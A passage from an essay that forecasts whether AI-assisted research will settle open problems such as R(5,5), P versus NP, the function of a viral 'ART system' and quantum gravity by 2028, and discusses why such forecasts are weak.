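2. Does a better score mean that the search is closer to its goal? It did for cap sets but not for the discrepancy problem.
3. If the answer requires covering every case, do a few choices already rule out most candidates? They did for the Pythagorean triples, but they don't for R(5,5).
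4. Has a related problem fallen recently to a method that might carry over? Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that techniques related to the unit distance proof solved other important problems within days.
5. In a laboratory science, is there a quick test of the thing people actually want to know?

Before 2026, answering "no" to the first three questions would have been good evidence that a mathematical problem would not be solved quickly. The fourth question has mattered more since then, because language models have proved many statements that no single example or counterexample could settle.

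### Four open questions

The percentages below are judgements about whether people will have an answer by the end of 2028. No formula produced them.

Finding the exact value of R(5,5) probably requires an exhaustive proof, since long searches suggest that 43 points have no good colouring. Solvers are poorly suited to this problem, but a computer could check a proof, and the upper bound has been falling. The chance of finding the exact value is about 20%, and the chance of lowering the upper bound further is perhaps 65%.

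*Is P equal to NP?* No simple search applies, and there is no way to score partial progress. But models from more than one company have just settled related questions about the limits of computation in quick succession. The barriers to a proof and the weakness of the bound for the permanent are reasons for caution. The chance of a proof either way is about 35%, which would be far too high if Fortnow is right that the known methods lead nowhere.

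*What does the ART system do?* The ART system is the viral enzyme with a row of repeats that Claude agents reported in September. Biologists can test its function fairly quickly by disabling the genes and seeing what changes when the virus infects a cell, and at least two groups are interested. After noticing the CRISPR repeats, biologists took twenty years to show that they help bacteria resist viruses, but their tools are far better now. The chance that a published experiment establishes the ART system's main function is about 65%. The test could easily miss that function if the system matters only under unusual conditions.

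In an interview, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) discuss how gravity fits with quantum physics as one of the great unsolved questions, and Hassabis says that progress on such fundamental questions has been slow for over fifty years. AI could propose theories and check that their mathematics is consistent. But physicists expect the clearest effects of quantum gravity at energies about 10¹⁵ times higher than the largest particle collider reaches, so there is no quick test and very little data. The chance of an experimentally confirmed theory is about 1%. An important mathematical advance is much more likely, but it would not show which theory describes the world.

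### Why these forecasts are weak

Forecasters learn mostly from successes. Li notes that published reports of AI assistance in science present their cases as curated examples, not systematic samples. Forecasts are also reported selectively. Under Aaronson's post on the Riemann hypothesis, one commenter reminded readers that he had bet a penny on a solution by the end of 2027, but people whose bold bets had failed had no reason to comment.

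Success rates also depend on who chose the list of problems. Leech and colleagues contrast OpenAI's 9% in October with a 45% rate from an earlier announcement. The lists were different, so the gap doesn't mean that the model got worse, but a forecast based only on the first rate would be very different from one based only on the second.

Computing budgets are mostly secret. Gasarch cites three news sources that put OpenAI's cost at about $15 million, more than three times the highest estimate based on the company's own figures for an average result. It is unclear whether the $15 million covers the whole October release or mainly the Navier–Stokes problem. If a result needed unusually heavy computing, outsiders can't tell whether a similar problem could be solved on an ordinary budget.

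Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies have at least one major unpublished result in cryptography, though he doesn't know what it is. Factoring might therefore be a weaker counterexample to Wei's law than it appears.

AI systems change faster than forecasters can collect evidence about them. Epoch AI's long run of failed attempts on the Erdős conjectures was a poor guide within two months. Companies will probably replace their best models several times during the period covered by the 2028 forecasts.

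A long run of failed AI attempts would also be hard to interpret. Gasarch asks whether ten years without an AI solution would show that a problem needs new techniques, and answers "Probably not". AI may never try every connection between areas of mathematics, and companies might stop paying for the attempts.
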